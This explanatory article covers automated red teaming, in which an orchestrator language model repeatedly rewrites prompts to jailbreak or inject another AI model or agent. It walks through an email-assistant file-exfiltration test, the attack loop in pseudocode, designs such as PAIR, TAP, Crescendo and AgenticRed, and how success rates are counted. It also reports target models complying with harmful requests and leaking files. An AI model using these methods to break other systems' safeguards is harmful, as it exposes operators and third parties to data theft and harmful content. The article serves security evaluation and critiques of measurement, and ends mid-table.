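# Orchestrator-driven prompting: one language model driving another agent, in security testing and in attacks

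## What it means for one language model to drive another

In orchestrator-driven prompting, one language model writes instructions for a second AI system, observes the system's replies and actions, and writes new instructions until it reaches a goal or uses up a budget. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in a piece of text (the prompt) and generates a continuation. Security testers use the technique to look for weaknesses in AI systems and to run groups of AI systems that look for weaknesses in ordinary software. Attackers can use it too, with much the same code.

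### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a company wants to give its staff an email assistant. The assistant can search the shared drive, read a mailbox and send messages, and the company has instructed it never to send private files to outside addresses. Before the launch, the security team wants to know whether the assistant will follow that rule. The team puts a dummy file labeled "private" on the drive, opens a mailbox outside the company, and gives a second language model the goal of getting the assistant to send the file to that mailbox within ten tries.

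The second model first asks for the file outright. The assistant looks the file up, finds the label and declines, replying that the file is private and the address is outside the company. A small program checks the outside mailbox, finds it empty and records a failure. The second model receives the refusal and the program's verdict, then writes a new request that gives an ordinary business reason for sending the file. The assistant attaches the file and sends it. The program finds the message in the outside mailbox, records a success and ends the run. The security team can then fix the weakness before any real file depends on the rule.

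The company wrote its rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. The assistant is an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* describes an agent as a model with tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* adds that the model works in a loop, using a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next step until the task is finished or a limit stops it.

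When the agent searches the drive, its model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and the values to run it with. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and returns the result as text. Testers look for cases where this software runs a call without checking whether the user is allowed to make it. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, an article from a security consultancy, describes an AI assistant in a lab environment with tools for checking the weather, fetching company documents and sending mail. The application put a note about the user's role before each message and relied on the model to follow it. No code checked the user's permission before a tool ran. The model refused to fetch a confidential document in one test case, but complied in another that used a different document and pretext.

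In the email test, the orchestrator is the model that writes the requests, reads the results and decides what to send next. The email assistant is the target agent, whose behaviour is under test. The mailbox check is the judge, which decides whether an attempt reached its goal. A judge can also be another language model, and such judges make mistakes. In the NVISO test, the grading model missed a successful break that the author found when reading the results by hand. Each attempt leaves a trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful, and the two rates can differ widely. In the email test, one of two attempts succeeded, a rate of 50% by attempts, and the only goal was reached, a rate of 100% by goals.

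Scope means the systems and actions that the owner has authorised for a test. Here it covers the dummy file, the assistant and the outside mailbox, but not the payroll folder, even if the assistant has access to it.

The example can't establish that rewriting the request made it succeed. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so the first request might also have succeeded if sent again word for word. NVISO's results are hard to interpret because the test was small. The lab assistant first passed 93.33% of the test cases, and counting the one missed break lowered that to 86.66%. One case moved the rate by almost seven points, so there were about fifteen cases. A second run, with a strategy that keeps revising its prompts, gave 73.3%. If that is a pass rate, as seems intended, the second run had two more breaks. Revising the prompts may have helped, but the difference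 could also be luck.

### The model and the code around it

In the email test, the orchestrator only wrote two requests. An ordinary program, the orchestration code, sent them to the assistant, called the judge, returned the verdict, counted the tries and stopped the run. People often call this program "the orchestrator" too, which causes much confusion.

The word "orchestrator" can refer to a program or to a language model. In one version of the documentation for PyRIT, an open-source framework for testing AI systems, Microsoft describes a program named RedTeamingOrchestrator. It sends a prompt to the target, then sends the target's response to a "red teaming chat", the language model that writes the prompts. By default, it allows five turns. In the documentation of a later version, Microsoft calls the code "attack" and "executor" and the prompt-writing model "adversarial chat", so a reader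 comparing the two can easily mistake a change of labels for a change of design. In a single article, Anthropic describes the orchestrator as a central model that hands out work to other models, but also defines a workflow as a system in which predefined code paths do the orchestrating.

Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The email test is a workflow because the orchestrator chooses the words but can't skip the judge or make more than ten attempts.

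Other systems leave much more to the model. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a page of developer documentation, describes a main agent that can create subagents, send them messages, wait for them and interrupt them. The main agent requests these actions, and the surrounding code, which OpenAI calls the harness, carries them out. By default, at most six subagents can run at once. Within that limit, the main agent decides how to divide the task. The subagents inherit credentials for the outside tools that the developer has configured.

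Limits on a test are more reliable when code enforces them than when a prompt states them. Code enforces the cap of ten tries, so it holds whatever either model writes. The company's rule about private files is in a prompt, so it holds only as long as the assistant's model follows it.

### Three arrangements

In the email test, the orchestrator and the agent work against each other. The orchestrator is the tester's model, and it probes the agent under test. Many tests send a fixed list of requests instead, but a tester may use a model because real opponents don't work from a fixed list. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence it meets, and an orchestrator that reads each refusal before it writes the next request roughly imitates such an attacker.

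Penetration testers instead use an orchestrator to direct worker agents in testing a website, a program or a network. Each worker carries out a subtask, and nobody is trying to fool the workers. One might list the machines on a network while another examines a login page, and the orchestrator uses both reports to decide where to look next. The pattern comes from general-purpose software. Anthropic recommends it for complex tasks whose subtasks can't be predicted in advance, such as large code changes and searches across many sources. Breaking into a network fits that description well, since each discovery changes what is worth trying. The weak point is the reporting, because the orchestrator's only information about the network comes from the workers, which in turn depend on the orchestrator to explain the purpose of the job.

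An attacker's model can direct an agent to do harm in either of these ways. The agent may belong to the victim, as in the email test, but with a genuine file and a mailbox the company doesn't know about. Or the attacker may run the agents, as in a penetration test, but without the network owner's consent. The software can be the same as in an authorized test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's account of its own testing (2025), discusses PyRIT under the heading "Tools and weapons" and notes that the framework can jailbreak a target model automatically with the help of an uncensored version of a powerful model such as GPT-4.

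### Jailbreaks, injections and permission

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for building a bomb. In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim than the attacker. Someone else places instructions in content the agent will process, such as an email or a web page, and those instructions divert the agent from the user's request. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as one body of text and can't reliably tell them apart.

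The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, distinguished it from jailbreaking, but later usage has blurred the distinction. Many writers now call it "direct" prompt injection when a user types something that overrides the developer's instructions, and "indirect" prompt injection when the instructions arrive in outside content. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to the OECD's summary, the part on generative AI covers both kinds of injection, misuse violations and the security of AI agents. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which kind of attack each paper tested, because the label alone is not enough to identify it.

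Neither of the two terms quite fits the email test. The request came directly from someone posing as an employee, so it wasn't an injection in the narrower sense. The rule it broke came from the company rather than the model's developer, so it wasn't quite a jailbreak either. NVISO tested for the same kind of failure under an older term from web security, broken access control, which seems to describe it better. The example would become a prompt injection if the orchestrator instead wrote an email that the assistant would come across while doing something else for its user. The loop of writing, reading and rewriting would stay the same.

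Red teaming is authorised probing of a system by people or models who play the attacker. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into software or a network to report its weaknesses, and it needs more detailed permission. A red team that questions a chat model gets text back, and the model's operator can approve that without anyone else's consent. A penetration test reaches into machines that may hold other people's data or run a business, so the owner must specify beforehand which machines the testers may touch and what they may do there.

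That difference is much smaller for agents with tools. A red team that probes a live email assistant can cause it to send real messages, and the server that sends them may belong to a supplier who never agreed to the test. Red teaming an agent therefore needs either a scope as explicit as that of a penetration test or a setting where the agent's actions have no real effects. NVISO used such a setting, with three tools that contacted no outside service and returned invented data.

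Prompts also do not reliably show whether a test is permitted. An instruction to examine a server for weaknesses may be worded identically whether the server's owner signed a contract for the test or has never heard of the sender. A statement from the orchestrator that the test is authorised is not proof, because an attacker can include the same statement.

### From test questions to agents with tools

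Testers used to write their prompts by hand, which limited how many failures they could find. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a model to write the prompts instead. The model generated half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) flagged offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. In this first experiment, the question-writing model received none of the replies. In later variants, the classifier's scores influenced what it wrote. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for questions that drew offensive replies, and this raised the rate above 40%. However, that version's questions were less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible".

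The back-and-forth of the email test appeared in 2023, when Chao, Robey and colleagues published *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. They set an "attacker" model, their word for the orchestrator, against a target model, and after every failed try showed the attacker the target's reply and the judge's verdict. The method needed no access to the target's internals and used at most 90 queries per harmful request, compared with around 256,000 for the automated method they tested it against. It found a jailbreak for 88% of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-13B, an open model, for 48% on GPT-4 and for none on Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The targets also had no tools, so the worst they could do was produce harmful text.

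From 2024 onwards, researchers could direct automated attacks at agents that use tools. *AgentDojo* (2024) provides simulated settings in which an agent handles email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. It includes 70 tools, 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as having a security code mailed to an outside address. The attacker's text sits inside the messages and files that the agent reads. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program then inspects the simulated world to check whether the email went out or the money moved, so no language model has to interpret the agent's reply. AgentDojo provides the target and the check for success but no orchestrator, and researchers can connect their own. Meanwhile, Microsoft's red team had moved from fully manual probing to work supported by automation by January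 2025, and the attack strategies built into PyRIT included the one that Chao and colleagues had published fifteen months earlier.

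## The loop step by step

An orchestrator attached to a target such as AgentDojo's runs a short cycle over and over. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide the cycle into four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the best and update the method. They apply the scheme to every sort of attack, including the ones people write by hand, and used it to break twelve published defences. With a language model as the attacker, it looks roughly like this:

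```
inputs: goal, target agent, judge, query budget
record = empty

while the budget allows another query:
    candidates = PROPOSE(goal, record)
    for each candidate:
        response = target agent(candidate)
        score = SCORE(goal, response)
        if the goal is reached: return candidate and response
    kept = SELECT(candidates, scores)
    record = UPDATE(record, kept)

return "not reached within this budget"
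```

Only the PROPOSE line always needs the orchestrator. Orchestration code runs the rest, though a language model often does the scoring. A run that ends at the last line shows only that this orchestrator failed within this budget, not that the target is safe.

The email test was close to the simplest possible case. Each round had only one request, so there was nothing to select, and the update only added the refusal and the verdict to the text the orchestrator would read next.

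### What each step does and how it fails

PROPOSE takes the goal and the record of earlier attempts and returns one or more new prompts. It can fail if the orchestrator refuses, since most chat models have safety training. Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models against the same target. GPT-3.5, the largest by their count, found jailbreaks for only 69% of the goals, while the far smaller Vicuna managed 78% and Mixtral 88%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was held back by its safety training and by trouble keeping to the required output format. Orchestrators can also get stuck repeating themselves, which made results worse beyond fifty steps in one stream of attempts. And a prompt can drift during revision until it asks for something no target would refuse.

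SCORE takes the goal and the target's response (for an agent with tools, the whole trajectory) and returns a verdict, a number or a comment. A yes or no doesn't distinguish a near miss from a refusal, and Nasr and colleagues argue that using only this signal essentially turns the loop into a random search. In their search, a separate critic model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, and the orchestrator also reads the target's output. Tool calls can show partial progress, such as when an agent opens the right file but declines to send it.

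A finer score is also easier to game. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained the attacker model on its scores, and it learned to raise them by repeating a string many times. The repetition was no evidence about the defence. They checked all their attacks by hand to rule out such cases. Judges also make ordinary mistakes, which directly affect the published rates.

SELECT chooses which scored candidates the next round will build on. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) kept the ten best prompts of each round and used a filter to delete prompts that had drifted from the goal. Without the filter, the success rate on 50 goals fell from 84% to 72%. They attribute the drop to stray prompts, which can fill all ten places and push out the useful ones. Their code also breaks ties arbitrarily, so when every reply in a round gets the lowest score, the choice of which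 prompts to keep is arbitrary. To preserve variety, Nasr and colleagues group candidates by length and diversity and keep the best in each group. They doubt that the exact choice of algorithm matters much.

UPDATE changes what the next round starts from, and designs differ most in this step. The simplest designs add the latest failure to the orchestrator's context. The search by Nasr and colleagues stores past attempts in a database and shows the orchestrator a sample of them. In their reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker model makes five tries per session, and after many sessions training adjusts its weights, so the improvement lasts.

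More updating doesn't always help. The search attack had a budget of 800 queries but usually levelled off after 100 to 200. Against one defence, however, the trained attacker's scores stayed low until it found a few prompts that partly worked, and then they rose quickly. A tester who stopped before that rise would have wrongly judged the defence robust.

### Six designs

Four of the best-known designs date from 2023 and 2024. The models they attacked are obsolete, but later work still builds on their structure.

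**PAIR**, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, has no real SELECT step. Each stream revises a single prompt, and thirty streams run in parallel for at most three steps each. Before writing a new prompt, the attacker assesses how the last one could be improved. The attacker works from the full history of its own stream, while the target receives only the current prompt.

PAIR uses thirty short streams because, in a test with streams of up to twelve steps, the first or second query was the most likely to succeed and returns diminished after that. Much of its strength therefore seems to come from starting new streams. Removing the self-assessment lowered success on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, but the paper's main results give 88% for what looks like the same unmodified method with the same attacker and target. Two runs of one method can apparently differ by almost as much, so it is hard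 to tell how much the self-assessment adds. Removing the examples from the attacker's instructions had a clearer effect, lowering success to 76%.

**TAP**, the method from *Tree of Attacks*, adds branching and selection to PAIR. The attacker writes four variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model deletes any that no longer ask for the goal, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as success and ends the run. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds. As in PAIR, the target has no memory of earlier attempts.

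These settings allow up to 340 queries per goal: 4 in the first round, 16 in the next and 40 in each of the other eight. TAP used far fewer in practice. Even against Llama-2-7B, where it reached only 4% of goals, it averaged 66.4 queries, so the filter must have cut away most of the tree. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP reached 84% of goals with an average of 22.5 queries. In the same comparison, PAIR reached 44% with an average of 47.1.

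Mehrotra and colleagues credit branching with most of the gain. Without it, success on GPT-4 Turbo dropped to 48%, although they restarted the unbranched version forty times per goal and counted any success. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the unbranched version averaged only 33.1 queries per goal. If all forty restarts ran on the goals where it failed, those restarts averaged fewer than two queries each, so most ended almost immediately. This is plausible, because a single off-topic prompt ends a chain that has no other branches.

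**Crescendo**, described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), requires a target that keeps the conversation history. The orchestrator opens with a harmless question and approaches the goal gradually, building each message on the target's previous answers. A judge that looks at one message at a time can easily miss the escalation. After a refusal, the orchestration code removes the refused exchange from the conversation and the orchestrator tries again. This requires control over the stored history, which a tester has when calling a model through an API but may not have when using a finished chat service.

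**GOAT** also holds a conversation, but its orchestrator chooses from a list of named techniques. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave it descriptions of seven techniques. Before each message, the orchestrator writes down its assessment of the target's last reply, then picks one technique or a combination. Testers can add a technique by describing it in the orchestrator's instructions, without writing new code. The written reasoning also gives a person reading the log some idea of why the attack changed direction.

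None of these four designs carries lessons from one goal to the next. **AutoRedTeamer** (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a memory of which techniques and combinations have worked and uses it to choose the next attack. Another part of the system looks for new techniques in research papers and adds them to the library. The order of testing matters with a memory like this, because the orchestrator has more information when it attacks later goals.

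**AgenticRed** (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to the attacking system itself. In the other designs, people wrote the orchestration code and the orchestrator wrote prompts. In this one, GPT-5 also writes the code. In each generation, it proposes three complete attacking systems. Each system attempts a sample of 16 goals, and the one with the highest success rate then attempts a sample of 50. Its code and results go into an archive that GPT-5 reads before the next generation. The systems also share a store of failed prompts so that they don't repeat them.

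The archive starts with two human-designed systems, and their quality affects the results. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger one, progress stalled after the second generation. That system had used the judge's confidence as a graded score, so removing it took away a worked example of informative feedback, though GPT-5 still had the tools to build such feedback. Results also depended on which model wrote the code. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5, it barely improved on the archive.

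After ten generations, the best system reached 96% of the goals on Llama-2-7B, compared with the 4% that PAIR and TAP each reported on that model in their own papers. It then reached 100% on GPT-5.1 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the search had never queried either model. Each figure is the share of goals reached after many queries per goal, as scored by an automated judge. Yuan and colleagues found the same known techniques in the designs of nearly every generation and describe this as a sign of mode collapse, a model's tendency to settle on a few similar answers.

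The six designs compare as follows. For AgenticRed, the table separates the model that designs attacking systems from the systems themselves.

| Design | What the orchestrator sees | Does the target remember earlier turns? | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Prompts, replies and verdicts in its own stream | No | At most 90 per goal; 10.0 per success on Vicuna-13B, 23.7 on GPT-4 |
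| TAP | Prompts, replies and scores on its own branch | No | At most 340 per goal; averages from 11.8 (Vicuna-13B) to 116.2 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Crescendo | The conversation and the judge's assessments | Yes, except for exchanges the code has removed | One per turn, plus one for each turn it retries |
| GOAT | The conversation and a list of techniques | Yes | One per turn, up to the tester's limit |
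| AutoRedTeamer | A record of what worked, including on other goals | Usually not, since it sends separate test cases | Depends on the techniques it picks |
| AgenticRed | Designer: code and results of earlier systems. Attacking system: replies and scores | No | 20 to 957 per success for the two finished systems, plus the search |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Chao and colleagues averaged over successful goals only, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues seem to have included failures, since they give averages even where a method never succeeded. The papers also used different goals, judges and targets. All the figures exclude calls to models other than the target. In TAP, each prompt that reaches the target requires one call to write it and another to check it, and scoring the reply takes a third.

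The gap is largest for AgenticRed. Each generation tests three systems on 16 goals each, then the winner on 50, for a total of 98 goals per generation and 980 over a full run. Each goal can take many queries. Yuan and colleagues put the cost of a run at $500 to $1,000. Almost all of that paid for five days of rented graphics processors to run the target, the attacker and the judge, while GPT-5 cost only about $10. An attacker could run those three privately on openly available models and send nothing to a commercial model until the system was ready.

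### The loop in PyRIT

Testers don't have to write the loop themselves. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Orchestrator*, a page from the older PyRIT documentation, shows the loop built from standard parts. The tester supplies an objective in plain words, connects an attacker model, a target and a scorer, and sets a turn limit.

In the four-step scheme, the attacker model in the basic PyRIT loop proposes one message per turn, and the scorer judges the reply. There is no selection, and the update adds the new exchange to the stored conversation. The loop is as simple as PAIR, but its target retains the earlier turns, as in Crescendo.

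The scorer in Microsoft's examples is also a language model. The tester writes a sentence describing what a successful reply contains, and the model returns true or false with a reason. In one example, the first reply gave background on the subject but not the instructions specified in the objective. The scorer returned false with an explanation, the attacker model sent another request, and the next reply was scored as a success. The result depends heavily on how the tester words the description. In another example, the scorer returned true for a reply that covered only one part of the procedure, which a stricter description might have excluded.

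PyRIT stores every conversation with an identifier, so a tester can load one, remove the last turns and continue from there. This helps when a connection fails partway through a run. The tester can also cut a conversation just before the target gave in and replay the next turn many times to check whether the success was due to chance.

Microsoft notes that the attacker model must run without serious content moderation. A run may therefore fail because the attacker model was poorly chosen, so the tester should read the conversation before crediting the target with resisting the attack. The tester can also add converters, small programs that transform each prompt on its way to the target. The target then receives different text from what the attacker model wrote, so the log should record both versions.

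The turn limit caps the length of a single conversation. PyRIT can run many objectives in parallel, and a tester can rerun the same objective, so the number of attempts behind a result can be far larger than the turn limit.

### The arithmetic of retries

A low success rate per attempt can add up to a high chance of success over a whole run. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of reaching the goal, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that fifty attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. A developer could therefore correctly report a 2% attack success rate per attempt for an agent that an attacker with fifty tries would break more often than not.

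That calculation assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 4% chance of success on half the goals and no chance on the other half, so the average is still 2%. After fifty attempts per goal, the orchestrator has reached about 87% of the first half (1 − 0.96^50) and none of the second, or about 43.5% of all goals. After a hundred attempts per goal, the total is about 49%, and it can never exceed 50%. If every goal were equally hard, the total after a hundred attempts would be about 87%.

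For *n* goals, where goal *i* has chance *p_i* per attempt, the expected share reached after *k* independent attempts is

(1/*n*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p_i*)^*k*]

For a given average chance of success, the expected share of goals reached over repeated attempts is highest when every goal has the same chance. So if attempts are independent, putting a pooled rate into the simple formula gives an upper limit, and the true figure can be far below it. If 2% of the goals succeed every time and the rest never do, fifty attempts reach 2% of the goals, the same as one attempt. Reporting success separately for each goal, rather than only as an average, lets readers tell these cases apart.

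Attempts are not independent if the orchestrator learns from earlier ones. With a constant 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 64%. If the orchestrator finds a better approach after the tenth attempt and raises the chance to 6% for the remaining forty, the total rises to about 93%. If it instead gets stuck on a bad idea and the chance drops to 0.5%, the total falls to about 33%. The chance of success is the same in all three cases for the first ten attempts, so a ten-attempt test can't predict the result of a fifty-attempt run.

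Comparing the success rates of later and earlier attempts is a misleading test of whether an orchestrator learns, because it achieves the easy goals first, which leaves the harder ones for later attempts. In the split example, an orchestrator that learns nothing starts with an average chance of 2% per attempt. After fifty attempts, most of the remaining goals are the impossible ones, and the average chance is under 0.5%. The diminishing returns that Chao and colleagues saw could come from an attacker that runs out of ideas, from a shrinking pool of vulnerable goals, or from both.

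Repeating the same prompt can gain less than the formula suggests. Chao and colleagues set the target's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. At that setting, the same prompt gets nearly the same reply every time. The variety in their runs came from the attacker model, which they ran at a temperature of 1.

Nasr and colleagues tested their search on GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 model, in AgentDojo scenarios with no added defence. The benchmark's fixed attack text never worked. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, taking a median of 58 queries when it did. A constant chance of about 1.2% per query would give that median. At that rate, a run of 800 queries would almost never fail, but a quarter of these runs did. So either some scenarios were much harder than others, or the search got stuck in some of them. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches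 in parallel would raise the success rate, which assumes that the search got stuck.

The fixed text's failure shows that varied attempts can succeed where a single prompt doesn't, but not how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from the number of tries. To separate the two, a tester can use the same number of queries on first attempts, written without any record of earlier failures, and compare the share of goals reached. For PAIR, that would mean comparing ninety streams of one step with thirty streams of three steps, using the same goals, target and judge.

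## What the success rates measure

Papers on these attacks usually lead with a single percentage. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports 97.14%. This figure doesn't mean that 97% of the attacks worked or that any one model complied with 97% of the requests.

### Four attackers, nine targets

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Hagendorff and colleagues used four of them as orchestrators and set each one against nine target chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The orchestrators tried to get the targets to comply with 70 requests for harmful help in seven categories, such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons. The orchestrator's system prompt contained the request, advice on handling refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. The target received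 only what the orchestrator wrote. Each conversation opened with a plain greeting and ran for ten turns, and the target kept the whole history.

The experiment covered 36 pairings, 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies. Three judge models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every reply from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the three scores. A 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. For the headline rate, a request counted as a success if at least one reply in any pairing reached 5. Each request received 360 replies across all pairings, and 68 of the 70 requests met this criterion.

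The four attackers performed very differently:

| Attacker | Requests that reached the top score | Mean harm score over all turns | Refusals it met in 6,300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 70, so they seem to follow the same rule as the headline rate, which counts a request as a success if any one of the nine targets gives a top-scoring reply. The targets differed even more. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43%, o4-mini to 34.29% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, which is two requests. Top scores were rare among single replies, making up 7.89% for cybercrime, the highest category, and 2.31% for drugs, the lowest, if those figures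 are shares of each category's replies.

Someone who only wants the information can use whichever model provides it, so the relevant figure for them is near 97%. For a company that runs Claude 4 Sonnet, that model's own rate of 2.86% is more relevant.

### What the controls can show

Hagendorff and colleagues also sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, without an orchestrator. The mean harm score stayed below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to only 4.28% of the requests. The conversations clearly drew more harmful content from the targets than the direct requests did, but the number of tries also differed. Each target gave 40 replies per request in the main experiment (four attackers, ten turns each) and apparently only one in the control.

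The number of tries can greatly affect the success rate, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found with Llama 2 7B Chat. An earlier study sent the model 160 unaltered requests once each and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature, counted a request as a success if any try worked, and got 83%. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, although with a different judge. Hagendorff and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where repeating a request changes little, so a fairer control would send each direct request 40 times at a higher temperature.

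A second control replaced the reasoning model with an ordinary one, DeepSeek-V3, which received the same instructions and attacked the nine targets with a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies reached the top score, and the mean was 0.885. This is weak evidence for Hagendorff and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning is essential to the attack. They tested only one ordinary model, and its mean was higher than that of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. The 900 replies also correspond to just ten requests, so four top scores could mean one to four successful requests. Under the rule used for the table, that is a success rate of 10% to 40%, compared with 12.86% for Qwen3 235B.

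The attacking models were also less autonomous than the title may suggest. When the system prompt only briefly told them to jailbreak the target, they did not appear able to do it. With the full instructions, they mostly used the strategies the prompt had suggested, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond that. So a non-expert could run this attack, but only after someone more skilled had written the prompt, which the researchers have not published.

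### Attackers that stop, persist or change sides

DeepSeek-R1 often stopped attacking after a success. Sometimes it refused to continue, citing ethical or safety constraints, and sometimes it only summarised what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and ask nothing more. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for deeper explanations and practical applications. This explains why Grok 3 Mini has the highest mean score in the table even though DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on more requests. The mean includes every turn after the first success, when the other two attackers had largely stopped attacking. In PAIR and TAP, the code ends the run at the first success, so this difference wouldn't appear.

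Qwen3 235B failed differently. Against its instructions, it often told the target which questions it was about to ask or explained its strategy. In other conversations it confused the two roles and tried to prevent a jailbreak instead of carrying one out. A tester who had only Qwen3 235B would have seen nine targets resist 61 of 70 requests and might have called them safe, although the same targets complied with 63 requests when DeepSeek-R1 was the attacker.

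Hagendorff and colleagues tested one defence. After every incoming message, they added a fixed note telling the target to refuse if the sender had sought something harmful in any earlier message. On ten requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, five of 900 replies reached the top score, and the mean of the maximum scores fell from 4.019 to 2.552. They do not establish how much the note would harm ordinary use.

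### An 85% that includes refusals

Dreadnode, a security company, has automated more of the tester's job with an agent that takes a goal in everyday language, chooses attack methods, and writes and runs the code for them (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*). In the paper's case study, the agent tested Llama Scout, a mid-size model that Meta released in April 2025, on 68 goals. It used TAP, Crescendo and a related method called Graph of Attacks, either on unchanged prompts or with one of four transformations, such as translation or an encoding. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, with no human-written code. The reported attack success rate was 85%.

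The paper's summary of results lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of the attacks), 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. The 85% is 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks. Jailbreaks and partial compliance add up to only 421, so at least 152 findings must come from attacks listed as refusals. The summary also lists exactly 152 low-severity findings, with scores from 0.3 up to 0.5, so the headline rate seems to count refusals that the judge scored a little above zero. The 59.5% is a better guide to how often the model complied.

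The success rates were 100% for Crescendo, 100% for Graph of Attacks and 96% for TAP. These can't be shares of the same 674 attacks either, because the overall rate of 85% is lower than all three. They may be shares of goals instead. Two methods that both score 100% can't be ranked, so a weak target is a poor choice for comparing attacks. The score for a single finding measures how fully the model complied, not how much damage the result could do, so a ransomware program and a job advertisement with gendered language both scored 1.0.

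The model Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge. If it misinterpreted a goal when writing the prompts, it could easily make the same mistake when grading the replies.

The case study shows that one person can run hundreds of attacks in an afternoon, and that Llama Scout resisted poorly, since even untransformed prompts had a reported success rate of 80%. It can't show how the agent would do against the best models of late 2026, and it doesn't show that the agent matches a skilled tester. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, there has been no formal comparison with expert humans, and a full assessment takes closer to days than hours. The paper's subtitle, "From Weeks to Hours", is therefore not based on a controlled test.

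### Older models as attackers

In *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (2025), Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM asked whether ordinary models can attack with a short instruction and no extra training. They used 100 harmful questions and four now-obsolete models (two sizes of Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo). They reported a harm score from 1 to 5, assigned by GPT-3.5 Turbo, instead of a success rate. They took the highest score in each five-turn conversation and averaged these scores over the questions.

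When each model attacked a copy of itself, the direct question averaged 1.07. Repeating a fixed sentence that asked for a different answer, with no orchestrator, averaged 1.23. An orchestrator averaged 1.52 when it opened with the harmful question and 1.74 when it could choose its own opening. The last three tactics each used five queries to the target, whereas the number of tries differed in Hagendorff's control with direct requests. The orchestrator's gain over the fixed sentence is therefore decent evidence that its writing matters.

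The highest average, 2.07, came from a tactic that tried five messages at each turn and kept the one that drew the most harmful reply. This tactic used 25 queries, compared with five for the version with one message per turn, and the same judge picked the replies and graded the result. For Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, Kour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two versions. Turns after the third or fourth added little.

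An average score also doesn't show how many attacks worked. A mean of 2.07 could come from 27% of the questions scoring 5 and the rest scoring 1, or from nearly all of them scoring 2.

Mixtral was both the best attacker and the weakest target, and the better attackers among the four models tended to be weaker targets. Kour and colleagues suggest that limited safety training may explain Mixtral's weakness as a target. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and DeepSeek-V3 was an exception in the experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, where it was the weakest of the nine targets but did poorly as an attacker.

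### One name for several fractions

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that "attack success rate" is a misleading name because the figure usually counts goals rather than attacks, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one published comparison, a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and another method scored 31%. Generation Exploitation generated 392 replies per request and picked the best one for judging, while the other method generated only one. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of success, a request would succeed about 98% of the time over 392 replies. The comparison therefore can't establish which method is better.

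The figures so far use several different rules:

| Figure | What it counts | What makes one a success |
|---|---|---|
| 97.14%, all pairings | 70 requests | One top score in 360 replies |
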